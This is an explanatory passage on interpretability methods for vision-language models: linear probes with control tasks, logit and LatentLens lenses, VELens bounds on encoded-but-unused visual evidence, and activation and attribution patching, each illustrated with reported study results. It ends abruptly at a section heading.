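To build a probe for the lamp's colour, a researcher collects photos of traffic lights, labels each one red or green and runs the VLM on them. For every photo, the researcher saves one hidden state h from a chosen layer, such as the state of the visual token that covers the lamp. The probe then computes

p(red) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the 2,560 weights in w and the offset b until the predictions fit the labels, while the VLM itself stays frozen. The researcher measures accuracy on photos that the probe has never seen, then repeats the procedure for each of the 34 layers. With more than two colours, w becomes a matrix with one row per colour.

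A linear probe can only take a weighted sum, so if it succeeds, the colour corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and researchers call it linearly encoded. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports probes for six colours at the connector's output, before the first layer of the language model. On newly generated test images for a visual-search task, the probes were right 100% of the time for a Qwen model, 99.8% for InternVL and 99.6% for Gemma. A distant lamp that shares its visual token with the housing and the sky would be a harder test.

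In real street photos, red lights usually appear with stopped cars, so a probe for red lights could score well by detecting brake lights. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one fact, such as whether a pedestrian is present. They produced 500 images per class at each of several distances, from 5 to 50 metres, and tested six small VLMs. The presence of a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was linearly encoded from the middle of the vision encoder to the last layer of the language model. A pedestrian's walking direction was not linearly encoded in individual tokens. Even simple facts quickly became harder to recover as distance increased, which is worrying for driving.

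Theodoridis and colleagues also corrected the scores for guessing. If a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy of a random guess, the corrected score is (a − c)/(1 − c), or zero if a is below c. An accuracy of 60% gives a corrected score of 0.5 when the probe chooses among five counts, but 0.2 on a yes-or-no question.

### When a high score means little

A probe is itself a learning system and may solve the task without much help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identified parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have encoded these tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

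selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer, known as an MLP probe, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have reached its score on the real task largely by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

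Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

For traffic lights, an equivalent control would assign each junction a random colour and label every photo of that junction with it. A probe that can learn those labels can recognise junctions. This becomes a problem if two frames from the same video, or two views of one junction, are split between the training and test data. The probe can then use the colour it learned for that junction, so its test accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would work in new places. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore used separate simulated towns for training and testing in every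 category. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, split their captions by image, so that no image contributed to both sets.

Other controls check where the information came from. Even a network with random weights passes on much of its input, so a successful probe does not prove that the model learned anything in training. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) controls for this by retraining the same probes on a language decoder with random weights.

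*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varies the prompt and uses probes to predict, from an object's visual tokens, whether the question refers to that object. When the question came before the image, probe accuracy rose from about 50% in early layers to a peak in the middle and late layers. When the prompt was empty, or described the objects but contained no question, accuracy stayed at 50% in every layer. The probes were therefore detecting information that the question added, rather than a visual trait that the relevant objects shared.

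### When a low score means little

A probe can fail because the researcher discarded the relevant information before training the probe. Storing every visual token at every layer for thousands of images takes a lot of space, so many studies average the tokens into one vector, which no longer shows where anything was in the image. For questions about left and right, Theodoridis and colleagues also averaged the tokens from each half of the image separately and joined the two vectors. Probes could then recover some spatial facts, especially at short distances.

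*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar case with counting. Probes on averaged features missed exact counts, but other methods, trained on more objects, recovered them from the individual patch tokens.

Garg and Shani found that a model can lose information when it condenses a whole sentence into one vector. They trained probes on captions such as "A cup is on a table", changed "on" to "beneath" and measured how often the probe predicted the new relation, minus the rate expected by chance. The score was 0.07 for the single vector that CLIP's text encoder takes from the end of a caption, and only 0.09 for an average of the caption's tokens. A probe given only word counts scored 0.37. The score at the position of the changed word was 0.93, close to the maximum of 0.94, which mainly shows that a word is still identifiable at its own position. The comparison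 with word counts matters more, because CLIP uses the single vector to match captions to images, and that vector preserves less about the relation than an unordered list of the caption's words.

A linear probe can also miss a fact that the model encodes nonlinearly. *SpatialProbe* (2026), a study of 18 VLMs, reports that linear probes recovered objects' geometry only slightly better than chance. More powerful MLP probes gave the same result, which makes it more likely that the information is really absent. Simple probes are thus better for showing that information is present, and more powerful ones for arguing that it is missing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still consider it inappropriate to conclude from low probe accuracy that a model does not encode a fact. They also warn that a very flexible probe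 may construct the fact from noise.

Neither a high nor a low probe score establishes whether the model uses the information, so Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

### Reading hidden states as words

A probe finds only what someone thought to label. Lenses are more open-ended, and Krojer and colleagues show that the common ones follow a single scheme. A lens has a set of reference vectors r₁, r₂, …, each with a description in words. It gives every reference vector a similarity score

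sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ)

and returns the descriptions with the highest scores. Lenses differ in their reference vectors and in the function f.

The embedding lens uses the vectors that the model looks up for text tokens at its input, and compares them with h by cosine similarity. If the visual token on the lamp lies closest to the input vectors of "red" and "lamp", those are its labels. The logit lens multiplies h by the model's output matrix, as if the current layer were the last:

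logits = W_U h.

Krojer and colleagues point out that both resemble linear probes but take their weights from the model instead of learning them from labelled data.

The logit lens can also produce a map. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) calculate the probability of one word, such as "cat", at every visual token and overlay the results on the image. Unlike an attribution map, this map shows where the word can be recovered, whether or not the answer depended on it.

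A problem with the logit lens is that the output matrix exists to predict the next token, and ordinary training never asks a VLM to predict anything at the position of a visual token. Krojer and colleagues tested an image containing the written word "couch". At that spot, the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible continuation, rather than "couch". States in early layers may also have a different format from those the output matrix normally receives. The tuned lens tries to correct this by learning a separate linear adjustment for each layer,

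logits = W_U(Wₗh + bₗ),

which it fits to the model's final predictions. Barez and colleagues caution that this can make intermediate states look more like the final output than they are. When Krojer and colleagues tried it on visual tokens, it did not improve the results.

A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a state h would affect the final layer. It averages these effects over many prompts into a matrix Jₗ, multiplies h by Jₗ, normalises the result and applies the output matrix. It therefore estimates which words a state promotes later in the output, as well as the next word. According to Barez and colleagues, it gives noisy results in early layers, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

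### What LatentLens found

Krojer and colleagues developed LatentLens to compare visual tokens with words in context, because they suspected that isolated vocabulary tokens were the wrong comparison. A vision encoder mixes information from the rest of the picture into a visual token before it reaches the language model, much as a word's hidden state in the middle of a sentence absorbs context. The researchers ran 2.99 million image captions through each language model and saved the words' hidden states at eight layers, keeping at most 20 versions of each vocabulary token. LatentLens compares a visual token with these states and returns the closest words with their captions. For instance, one visual token on a tower matched "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

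They tested 15 models: nine they assembled from three vision encoders and three language models, and six existing VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. The table gives the share of visual tokens that counted as interpretable, averaged over all models and layers.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity score | Nearest matches | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Rows of the output matrix | Inner product | Vocabulary tokens | 24% |
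| Embedding lens | Input vectors of text tokens | Cosine | Vocabulary tokens | 32% |
| LatentLens | States of words in captions | Cosine | Words in context | 68% |

GPT-5 made these judgements after seeing the image region and the five best matches from one lens. On 1,020 cases that people had also judged, its agreement with them was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The standard was generous because one suitable word out of five was enough, and that word could name something visible in the region, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. The figure of 68% can therefore include visual tokens that don't name their own patch. But the judge applied the same standard to all three lenses, so the large differences between them are still informative.

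The older lenses performed worst where their reference vectors were a poor match for the visual tokens. In the nine assembled models, the logit lens made fewer than 25% of visual tokens interpretable in the early layers, but 60% to 80% in the late layers of models built on the language model OLMo. LatentLens also revealed a possible reason for the embedding lens's poor results. Visual tokens entering the language model were often closest to word states from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, rather than to those at the input. Early visual tokens did carry meaning that could be expressed in words, but a researcher using only the older lenses might have missed it because those lenses compared the tokens with poorly matched vectors.

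LatentLens itself later provided another example. Only 33% to 35% of visual tokens had counted as interpretable under this method in two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low figures to a few word states that were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. They removed these false matches by rescaling each dimension of the visual and text states to have the same average and spread. Roughly 50% to 80% of visual tokens in the unchanged models then counted as interpretable across all layers.

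A result of "not interpretable" may thus reflect a limit of the tool rather than the model. This casts doubt on how Esmaeilkhani and Latecki explain their finding that logit-lens maps work poorly on Qwen2.5-VL. They attribute it to information moving from visual tokens to text tokens. But when the image comes before the question, the question's tokens cannot alter the visual tokens, and copying information from a vector does not delete it. A mismatch between the visual tokens' vectors and the output matrix could produce equally poor maps. To improve the maps, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tune the VLM so that patches inside an object's bounding box assign a high probability to its name and other patches a low one. This makes the maps much sharper, but they describe the retrained model, so they do not show how the original reached an answer.

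*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports that the embedding lens can identify concepts in visual tokens, but that its directions are very poor at changing the model's answers. Finding a word that fits a visual token therefore does not show that the concept caused the answer.

### Using probes to locate a counting failure

If a model gives a wrong answer, probes at successive stages can help to show how far the necessary information got. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, did this for counting black stones on a Go board. They trained a linear probe to detect whether a single visual token showed a black stone, applied it to all tokens and added up the results:

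N_H = Σᵢ probe(zᵢ).

They called this sum the hidden number, N_H. If N_G is the true number of stones and N_P is the model's answer, then |N_H − N_G| measures the error from the visual stage and |N_H − N_P| measures the error that arose afterwards.

They first built a small VLM that learned to count up to 99 characters in text but saw no images with more than 49 stones. It counted stones perfectly up to 49, but its accuracy dropped to 0% immediately above that. The probe, also trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, gave the correct sum up to 120, so the vision encoder had preserved the information needed to count them. When the researchers masked between one and five tokens that the probe had identified as stones, the model's answer fell by exactly the number masked. This is causal evidence that the small model counted using those tokens, at least within the range it had learned.

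Qwen3-VL-32B, a large VLM, showed a similar pattern on 6-by-6 boards. The accuracy of its answers fell sharply above five stones and approached zero by 15, but the number decoded from its internal states was off by less than 0.1 on average. Probe accuracy was 99.4% at the vision encoder, so poor visual encoding cannot explain the wrong answers. Probe accuracy stayed above 99% through the first 40 layers of the language model and declined mildly in the remaining layers.

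Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has the right quantity internally and fails only to turn it into a number word, but the probe alone does not establish this. It detects individual stones, and the researchers add them up, so their total could be accurate even if the model never computes one. Their better evidence comes from the small VLM, which had to judge whether an image and a text contained the same number of items. For much of the range from 50 to 99, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it could not name any total in that range correctly. This suggests that it has some sense of quantity, though not an exact count. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the probes show that the failure comes after the model detects the stones, but not whether it fails to add them up or to name the sum.

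### Comparing a probe with the picture itself

Dan (2026) applied probes to a different failure in *CueClash*, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes in which the flat image often misleads. For example, a cube close to the camera may look too wide to pass through a distant gap, although it would fit. Dan asked Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B to draw the objects' positions on a map from above. The maps compressed depth, keeping only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio of depth to width.

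The hidden states contained much better information than the maps. Dan trained linear regressions to predict each object's position from the average state of its visual tokens, using 7,002 objects in 1,252 scenes. The predictions accounted for 93% of the variation in depth (R² = 0.93) at layer 16 of the 4B model and 89% at layer 28 of the 8B model. Most of the information missing from the maps had therefore reached the language model.

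The hidden states held about as much information about depth as simple measurements of the picture, though perhaps in a more convenient form. Dan gave the same kind of regression exact pixel measurements from the picture, with no access to the VLM, and it reached 0.87. A more flexible method reached 0.95. Being able to read depth from the hidden states therefore doesn't show that the models had worked out the three-dimensional layout and merely failed to express it.

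The control mattered even more at the last token of the prompt. On most kinds of statement where the flat picture misleads, a probe there recovered the correct answer 65.8% of the time, while the 4B model was right only 51.0% of the time. But a control that used only the pixel measurements was right 65.2% of the time. The probe may therefore have worked out the answer from the same measurements, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that the model had the correct answer but gave a different one.

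The comparison with the maps also favours the probes, which were trained on the true positions and given the exact outline of every object. The models had to draw the maps without any practice, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty with drawing. Both models also did little better than chance when Dan gave them the exact coordinates as text, so reading the picture is not their only problem.

### VLM-Lens

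Extracting hidden states takes a good deal of programming, because each VLM names its layers differently and may need software that conflicts with another model's. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents VLM-Lens, a free toolkit that handles this work for 16 base models and more than 30 variants. VLM-Lens collects the states that probes and lenses need, but despite its name, it is not itself a lens like LatentLens.

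To use VLM-Lens, a user writes a short configuration file that names the model, a folder of images, the prompt and the layers to record. VLM-Lens attaches a hook, a small function that runs whenever the model computes one of those layers, and saves the layer's output to a database along with the image path, prompt and label. Each model runs in its own software environment to prevent conflicts. The user can then train probes on the stored states without running the VLM again.

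Sheta and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit with questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. For eight models, they averaged the states at a middle layer and the last layer, and trained MLP probes with 512 hidden units to predict the answers. Colour was the easiest property to recover across the models. Probes on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect for several properties, while those on LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than control probes trained on shuffled labels.

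Shuffled labels are a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's. If every example has its own random label, a probe can memorise the training set but learn nothing that helps on the test set, so even a powerful probe will score near chance. The control shows that the real labels are predictable from the states, but not how much the result depends on what the probe itself learned. VLM-Lens users can add a stricter control or a simple linear probe using the same stored states.

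Sheta and colleagues' list of models includes PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL but not Gemma 3 or Qwen3-VL. To study the traffic-light example with VLM-Lens, a developer may first have to write a class that loads Gemma 3 and prepares its inputs.

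## Does the model use the visual information it holds?

Suppose Gemma 3 4B answers "Green" for the photo of the red traffic light, and a probe on the lamp's visual token recovers red. The probe cannot explain why the model wrote "Green", but it helps narrow down where the fault lies. Developers need a better vision encoder if the colour never reached the language model, but if it did, they need to change how the language model finds and uses it.

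Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure how common each kind of error is. In a visual-representation failure, the model's internal states lack the evidence for the correct answer. In a visual-utilisation failure, the states contain the evidence but the model doesn't use it successfully. If φ = 1 means that the evidence is present, the quantity they want is

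μ = P(φ = 1 | the answer is wrong).

Nobody can observe φ directly. The simplest estimate of μ is the share of wrong answers for which a probe finds evidence of the right answer.

### How VELens looks for evidence

Their probe, VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), starts from the logit lens. For a question about the traffic light's colour, VELens takes the visual tokens inside a human-drawn outline of the light. At each token and layer it ranks the whole vocabulary and computes

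s = share of competing colour words that rank below "red".

If "red" outranks eight of ten competitors, s is 0.8. The word doesn't have to rank near the top of the vocabulary, which helps because the logit lens often ranks plausible continuations above words that describe what a region shows. VELens averages s over the tokens in the outline to get one score per layer. A logistic regression, trained on human labels, then turns the layer scores into a yes or no. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and the combined probe reports evidence only if both probes find it.

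Veikherman and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions about colour, material and shape, using 6,074 photos of crowded scenes. The best combination, which used VELens for the attribute and attention weights for the object, reached an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the attribute alone, a linear probe on Qwen did nearly as well as VELens for colour (0.92 against 0.94) and equally well for material. VELens can also test for a colour or material that was missing from its training data, which a linear probe with one classifier per value cannot do.

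The probe found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

### Bounding the unused share

These estimates could be too high if the probe guesses from irrelevant cues, or too low if it misses evidence that is there. Veikherman and colleagues therefore made two edited versions of each photo. One adds noise to the object to weaken the evidence, and the other blurs everything around the object to highlight it. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe misses the evidence in the original photo, and m₋ the share it misses after the noise. Let d = 1 − m be the share it detects in the original, and d₊ the share it detects after highlighting. Their theorem states that

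1 − m/m₋ ≤ μ ≤ d/d₊.

The lower bound follows from splitting the misses into two groups:

m = P(miss | evidence present) · μ + P(miss | evidence absent) · (1 − μ).

The first term can't be negative. If the probe outputs "no evidence" at least as often when evidence is absent as it does on the noisy photos, the second term is at least m₋(1 − μ). So m ≥ m₋(1 − μ), and rearranging gives the lower bound. The same argument applied to detections gives the upper bound.

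In a made-up example, the probe misses 20% of error cases normally and 80% once the evidence is blurred, and it detects 95% of them once the evidence is highlighted. The unused share is then between 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75 and 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84.

For the real models, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound is less useful because it would be about 97% for LLaVA, where highlighting raised detection in the model's errors only from 86.5% to 88.8%.

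Both bounds assume probe dominance, which means that, among the errors, the probe must be at least as good at recognising absent evidence as it is at reporting "no evidence" on the noisy photos, and at least as good at detecting present evidence as it is on the highlighted photos. This is plausible, but it fails if the probe guesses from context, for example by reporting wood for any café table. Suppose the evidence is present in only 60% of errors, and the probe detects all of it but also guesses correctly in half of the other 40%. It then reports "no evidence" in 20% of errors. If it reports "no evidence" in 80% of cases after blurring, because the blur also removes the context cues, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.75, although the true share is 0.60. Nobody can check the assumption directly because φ is hidden.

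The lower bound also depends on how much noise the researchers add. They chose 30%, at which the object is still recognisable, and got a bound of 77.5%. At 90% noise, detection in LLaVA's errors fell to 10.4%, and the same formula would have given a bound of about 85%, so 30% was the more cautious choice.

### Does more attention to the object help?

Directing the model towards an object should correct more errors when the model holds evidence it isn't using than when the evidence is absent. Veikherman and colleagues added a constant to the attention scores between the question's tokens and the visual tokens within the object's outline, at every layer and head. This multiplied the weights on the object by about 7.4 before normalisation. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. It also made 4.74% of the previously correct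 answers wrong.

The difference supports their diagnosis, though three quarters of the supposedly unused evidence stayed unused. The 12% also suggests that the probe missed some evidence, unless those corrections happened by chance, since there were few options to choose from.

The probe and the intervention both rely on the human-drawn outline, but the model has to find the object itself in photos that average more than 17 objects. Some of the 84.4% may therefore be failures to find the right object. Veikherman and colleagues reasonably count these as utilisation failures, but "encoded but unused" can easily suggest that the model worked out the answer and then discarded it.

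Training experiments also suggest that performance depends on how the model uses visual information. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four simulated environments by rewarding success. The model also became better at answering questions about pictures of those environments, by up to about 11 percentage points. In a grid game, a probe on the vision encoder scored between 65.6% and 68.9% throughout training, while a probe on layer 17 of the language model rose from 80.6% to a peak of 93.3%. Giving visual tokens a fixed attention bonus in the model without this training reproduced part of the improvement.

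The encoder's probe scored low, but it must have missed some of the information in the encoder's output. The language model receives everything it has about the picture through the encoder, yet the language model's probe scored higher even before training. The flat line therefore shows that the encoder's probe found no improvement, not that the encoder held only two thirds of the answers.

### Decodable but unused, used but barely decodable

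Probes and causal tests can disagree in both directions, as Huang and Chang (2025) showed in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image classifier with no language model, to count up to ten black shapes. The 12-layer model counted perfectly on its test images. It has one token per image patch and a CLS token, a summary position from which such classifiers normally take their answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens and used activation patching to test whether each token's state affected the answer.

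| Token | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object patch | Final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The result in the first row is the most surprising. Huang and Chang ran the model on a picture of two objects and on a copy with one of them removed. They then copied the remaining object's middle-layer state from the two-object run into the same position in the one-object run. The object looked the same in both pictures, but the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. The state must have carried something about the total, although a linear probe could barely decode it. That information was incomplete, since copying one object's state from a three-object picture into a run with only that object raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

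The other mismatches are fairly easy to explain. Once attention has stopped copying information from the object patches to the CLS token, the contents of those patches can't affect the answer, however easy they are to read. In the middle layers, the CLS token already holds a good count, but later layers keep adding to it and can undo the change made by patching. Results from one small classifier and 20 pairs of pictures are enough to show that a low probe score is no reason to skip the causal test, but not how often such mismatches occur in VLMs.

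A high probe score may not even help researchers choose which layer to intervene on. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

The probe's weights don't show which information matters to the model either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a text model, Gemma-2-9B, with a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a few active features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and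 deleting random ones changed 1%.

### Reading every fact and still getting the answer wrong

A model may also use each piece of evidence but fail to combine the pieces. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) tested this with pictures of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatible items. In the hardest version, the model had to choose three of eight items that stayed within the budgets for cost and weight, met rules on colour and type, and were all compatible with one another. Only one of the 56 possible sets was valid.

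Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but chose the valid set in only 19.75% of 400 cases. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also read every fact correctly and chose the valid set in 18.50%. To test whether a full grid of cards is harder to read than a single card, Dai and colleagues asked four smaller models about each card while showing the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got every fact right in 362 of the 400 grids, but chose the valid set in only 5.80% of those.

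Qwen2.5-VL-7B had more trouble identifying a set than finding the cards. It returned the right cards 97.50% of the time when the prompt described the three target items, but only 12.25% of the time when it had to work out the set from the rules. Much of the difficulty was non-visual, since Gemma-3-27B reached only 33.50% when given the same facts as text.

For eight items, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which ones belonged to the valid set with an AUC of 0.685 to 0.729, so the states contained some information about the solution. Dai and colleagues don't conclude that the model had solved the problem internally, because separate guesses about eight items may not form a valid set. Even a simple preference for cheap, light items might raise a probe's AUC above chance.

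They also tried to repair wrong answers. They altered pictures to make one unsuitable item look attractive, kept the cases where this misled the model, and then copied in the hidden states from the unaltered picture. With four items, replacing the states of the entire prompt in Qwen2.5-VL-3B restored the valid answer in 96% of cases at the first layer, 88% at block 24 and 3% at block 27. States from an unrelated picture restored none at the first layer. The high rate at the first layer is almost guaranteed, since replacing every state there is nearly the same as replacing the picture. The later results are more informative, because they suggest that the decision no longer depended much on the prompt's states by block 27.

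Accuracy depends heavily on how the answer is computed. On 195 of the eight-item cases, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 5.64% to 48.21% when it could write out its reasoning first. In another test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B only transcribed the cards and an ordinary program searched for the valid set, which raised accuracy from 11.75% to 96.75%. The model could therefore access the information in the picture, and its failure to use that information came mainly from difficulty applying several rules at once.

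### Answers that barely react to the picture

Another way to test whether a model uses visual evidence is to degrade the evidence and see whether the output changes. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this with six VLMs. An object detector located the region that each question was about, and a strong blur covered it. The Visual Sensitivity Index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the model's next-token probabilities p before the blur and p′ after it:

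VSI = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v)/p′(v)].

A score of zero means the blur changed nothing. Across three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples scored below 0.05, depending on the model and benchmark. The models also tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

Zhang then took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had scored below 0.05. A linear probe on each model's vision encoder distinguished the blurred images from the originals with 0.72 to 0.79 accuracy, but the models' most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracted the rate of token changes from the probe's accuracy and reported a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between encoder and language model.

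That subtraction exaggerates the gap. Guessing would be right half the time, and the usual correction for this lowers the probes' score to about 0.44 to 0.58. The subtraction also compares different tasks, since the probes detect blur while the model might be asked whether there is a spoon, and a blurred spoon may still be recognisable. The same probes scored 0.86 to 0.91 on images where the models did react, which suggests that the blur altered those images more.

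Some insensitivity is sensible. One of the benchmarks, POPE, asks about absent objects as often as present ones, yet the detector drew a box for more than 97% of its questions. If there is no spoon in the photo, blurring whatever the detector mistook for one should leave the answer "No" unchanged. In a sample of 200 questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole image instead reduced the insensitive share from about 42% to 6%. The large figures therefore do not mean that VLMs ignore their images.

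An answer that stays the same when the image is altered can still be correct. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole images in steps until no outlines remained. On a corrected version of POPE, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. In Genpei Zhang's data, Qwen3-VL-8B made more errors on the least sensitive fifth of POPE samples than on the most sensitive fifth (10.5% against 0%), but fewer on the MMVP benchmark (15% against 25%). Low sensitivity is a reason to check an answer more closely, but a poor basis for rejecting it automatically.

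### Can a probe extract what the model cannot?

All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the VELens estimates come from two models with about 7 billion each. Written reasoning had a large effect in Dai and colleagues' test, which is a good reason not to apply the percentages to stronger models. VELens also covers only questions about one attribute of one object. Veikherman and colleagues note that relations and counts would need a different probe, because finding a cat and a dog does not establish which is on the left. When a question also requires outside knowledge, errors can no longer be divided into missing and unused visual evidence, since the model may have used the picture correctly and lacked the knowledge.

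The model may also have no mechanism for extracting what a trained probe can extract. Zhaoning Zhang (2026) examined this in *Seen but Unsaid* with pairs of images. The first image contained several squiggles, one of them marked, and the second contained four labelled squiggles, including an exact copy of the marked one. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the copy 41% of the time. A probe that compared the correct regions directly was right every time, but matching identical pixels is easy once the locations are known. A fairer probe, which used only the hidden state from which the model produces its answer, scored 64%.

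Zhaoning Zhang then edited that hidden state along the directions the probe used. Removing the signal, or making it two or four times stronger, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that the model's answer did not depend on this signal at that layer, but the result is not conclusive, because the answer was hard to change there by any means. Even pushing the state directly towards another answer letter switched the answer to that letter in only 2.8% to 3.8% of the squiggle cases.

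Photographs gave a different result. When the task was to match the same part of two different objects, such as the ears of two cats, the probe at the answer position, where the model forms its answer, did no better than the model, at about 43%. A probe on the relevant image regions scored about 16 points higher, so the visual tokens held information that had not reached the answer position. Training about 0.02% of the model's parameters, all in attention heads that compare the two images, then raised its accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. The language model could therefore learn to use the information in the visual tokens with only a small change.

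## Which parts of the network carry visual evidence to the answer?

Huang and Chang changed an image classifier's count by copying a single hidden state from one run into another. Researchers can trace visual evidence from the image to the answer in a VLM by repeating this swap at every layer and at different token positions.

### Activation patching

The method needs two inputs that lead to different answers, such as the photo of the red traffic light and a copy in which someone has recoloured the lamp green. The model then runs three times with the same question:

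1. In the clean run, it processes the original photo, and the researcher saves its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the altered photo.
3. In the patched run, it processes the altered photo again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the hidden state with the one from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, score each run by Δ, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the incorrect one. The indirect effect of a component c is

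IE(c) = Δ_patched(c) − Δ_corrupted,

and the total effect is

TE = Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted.

The ratio IE/TE is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result.

Suppose "Red" leads "Green" by 3 points in the clean run and trails by 2 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 5. The table shows invented results for four patches, with IE/TE in brackets.

| Patched state | Δ after patching at layer 10 | Δ after patching at layer 30 |
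|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens on the lamp | +2.0 (0.80) | −2.0 (0) |
| Last token of the prompt | −1.9 (0.02) | +2.9 (0.98) |

At layer 10, the colour information that decides the answer is still in the lamp's tokens. By layer 30 it has reached the last token, and changing the lamp's tokens no longer affects the answer. The two ratios, 0.80 and 0.98, measure the same information at different points on its route, so they can add up to more than 1.

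### Ablation and attention blocking

Ablation removes a component's contribution. If the model stops answering "Red" when a researcher removes one attention head, that head was necessary for the answer on this input. Patching replaces the contribution with one from another input to test whether the new state is enough to change the answer.

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for that head. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, later layers were trained with that vector present, and removing it can disrupt them even if the head carries nothing specific to the picture. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) therefore replace the head's output with its average over many inputs, computed separately for image and text tokens.

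Abhinandan and colleagues used attention blocking in their study of question order. Blocking some connections also strengthens others, because the softmax spreads the blocked weight over the remaining tokens.

### Attribution patching

Gemma 3 4B has 34 × 8 = 272 attention heads in its language model, so patching each of them once takes 272 extra runs for a single pair of images. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

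AP(c) = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M.

Here a is the component's activation, M is the quantity of interest, such as Δ, and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to a in the corrupted run. The formula multiplies the size of the swap by the model's sensitivity to small changes in a, so, like other gradient methods, it can be inaccurate when the swap is large.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching estimates with the results of real patching in two models that control robots. The correlation between them was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. For one kind of altered instruction in π0.5, the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive at several layers where the real effect was strongly negative. Attribution patching is therefore useful for choosing candidates, which must then be confirmed with real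 patching.

### How to corrupt an image

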